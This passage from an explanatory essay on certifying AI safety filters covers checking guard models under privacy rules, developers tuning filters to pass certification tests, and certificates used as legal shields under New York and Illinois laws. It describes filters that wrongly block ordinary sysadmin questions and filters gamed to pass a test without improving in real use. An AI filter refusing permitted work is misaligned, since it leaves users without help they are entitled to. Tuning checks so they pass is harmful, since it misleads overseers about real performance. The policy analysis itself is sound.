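Privacy is a stronger objection than cost, because some services promise customers that no employee will read their requests. Software can sometimes do the checking instead, but the strictest rules bar even software from reading the text. Faulkner and colleagues therefore tried giving a checker only a scrambled numerical fingerprint of each request. The checker was 3 percentage points more accurate than assuming that every decision was right for one guard model, but made almost no difference for the other two. A service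 with such rules would have to ask users for permission to read a sample, and attackers are unlikely to agree.

### How a certificate can backfire

Any test that decides which filters people buy gives developers a reason to tune their filters to it. A test for false blocks is as easy to exploit as one for misses. A developer could train a filter to allow the well-known questions about killing a computer process, and the filter could then pass the test while still blocking less familiar questions from system administrators.

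A stricter test might lead developers to tune their filters to the test even more, because it would raise the reward for passing. Keeping the test prompts secret helps, and so does comparing certified results with samples of real traffic. If filters score better on the test every year but reviewers find as many errors as before in real use, developers are probably tuning to the test. The certifying body would then have to change it, which may be unpopular with companies that have just passed.

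A certificate could also protect its holder from blame. Lindsay defended the X-Lite by citing the federal criteria, and FHWA's continued payments for the ET-Plus helped Trinity overturn the fraud verdict. The Trinity case was about fraud, not injuries, but a company sued over a filter would probably make similar arguments.

Some legal protection for companies that pass may be reasonable, because they would have less reason to submit to a hard test if a passing result counted for nothing in court. But the protection should cover only the version of the filter and the conditions that were tested. A certificate based on English prompts, for example, should not excuse a failure in French that the company never looked for.

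New York's law addresses part of this problem. Its duties add to those under other laws, so complying with the law doesn't excuse a developer from ordinary legal duties. However, it gives injured people no new right to sue, and a developer can still argue that someone else caused the harm.

The Illinois senate's text prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could cite a clean audit as evidence that its statement was reasonable. An audit that described an unfixed weakness could count against the company. But the company may redact the public copy to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, so outsiders might never see that description.
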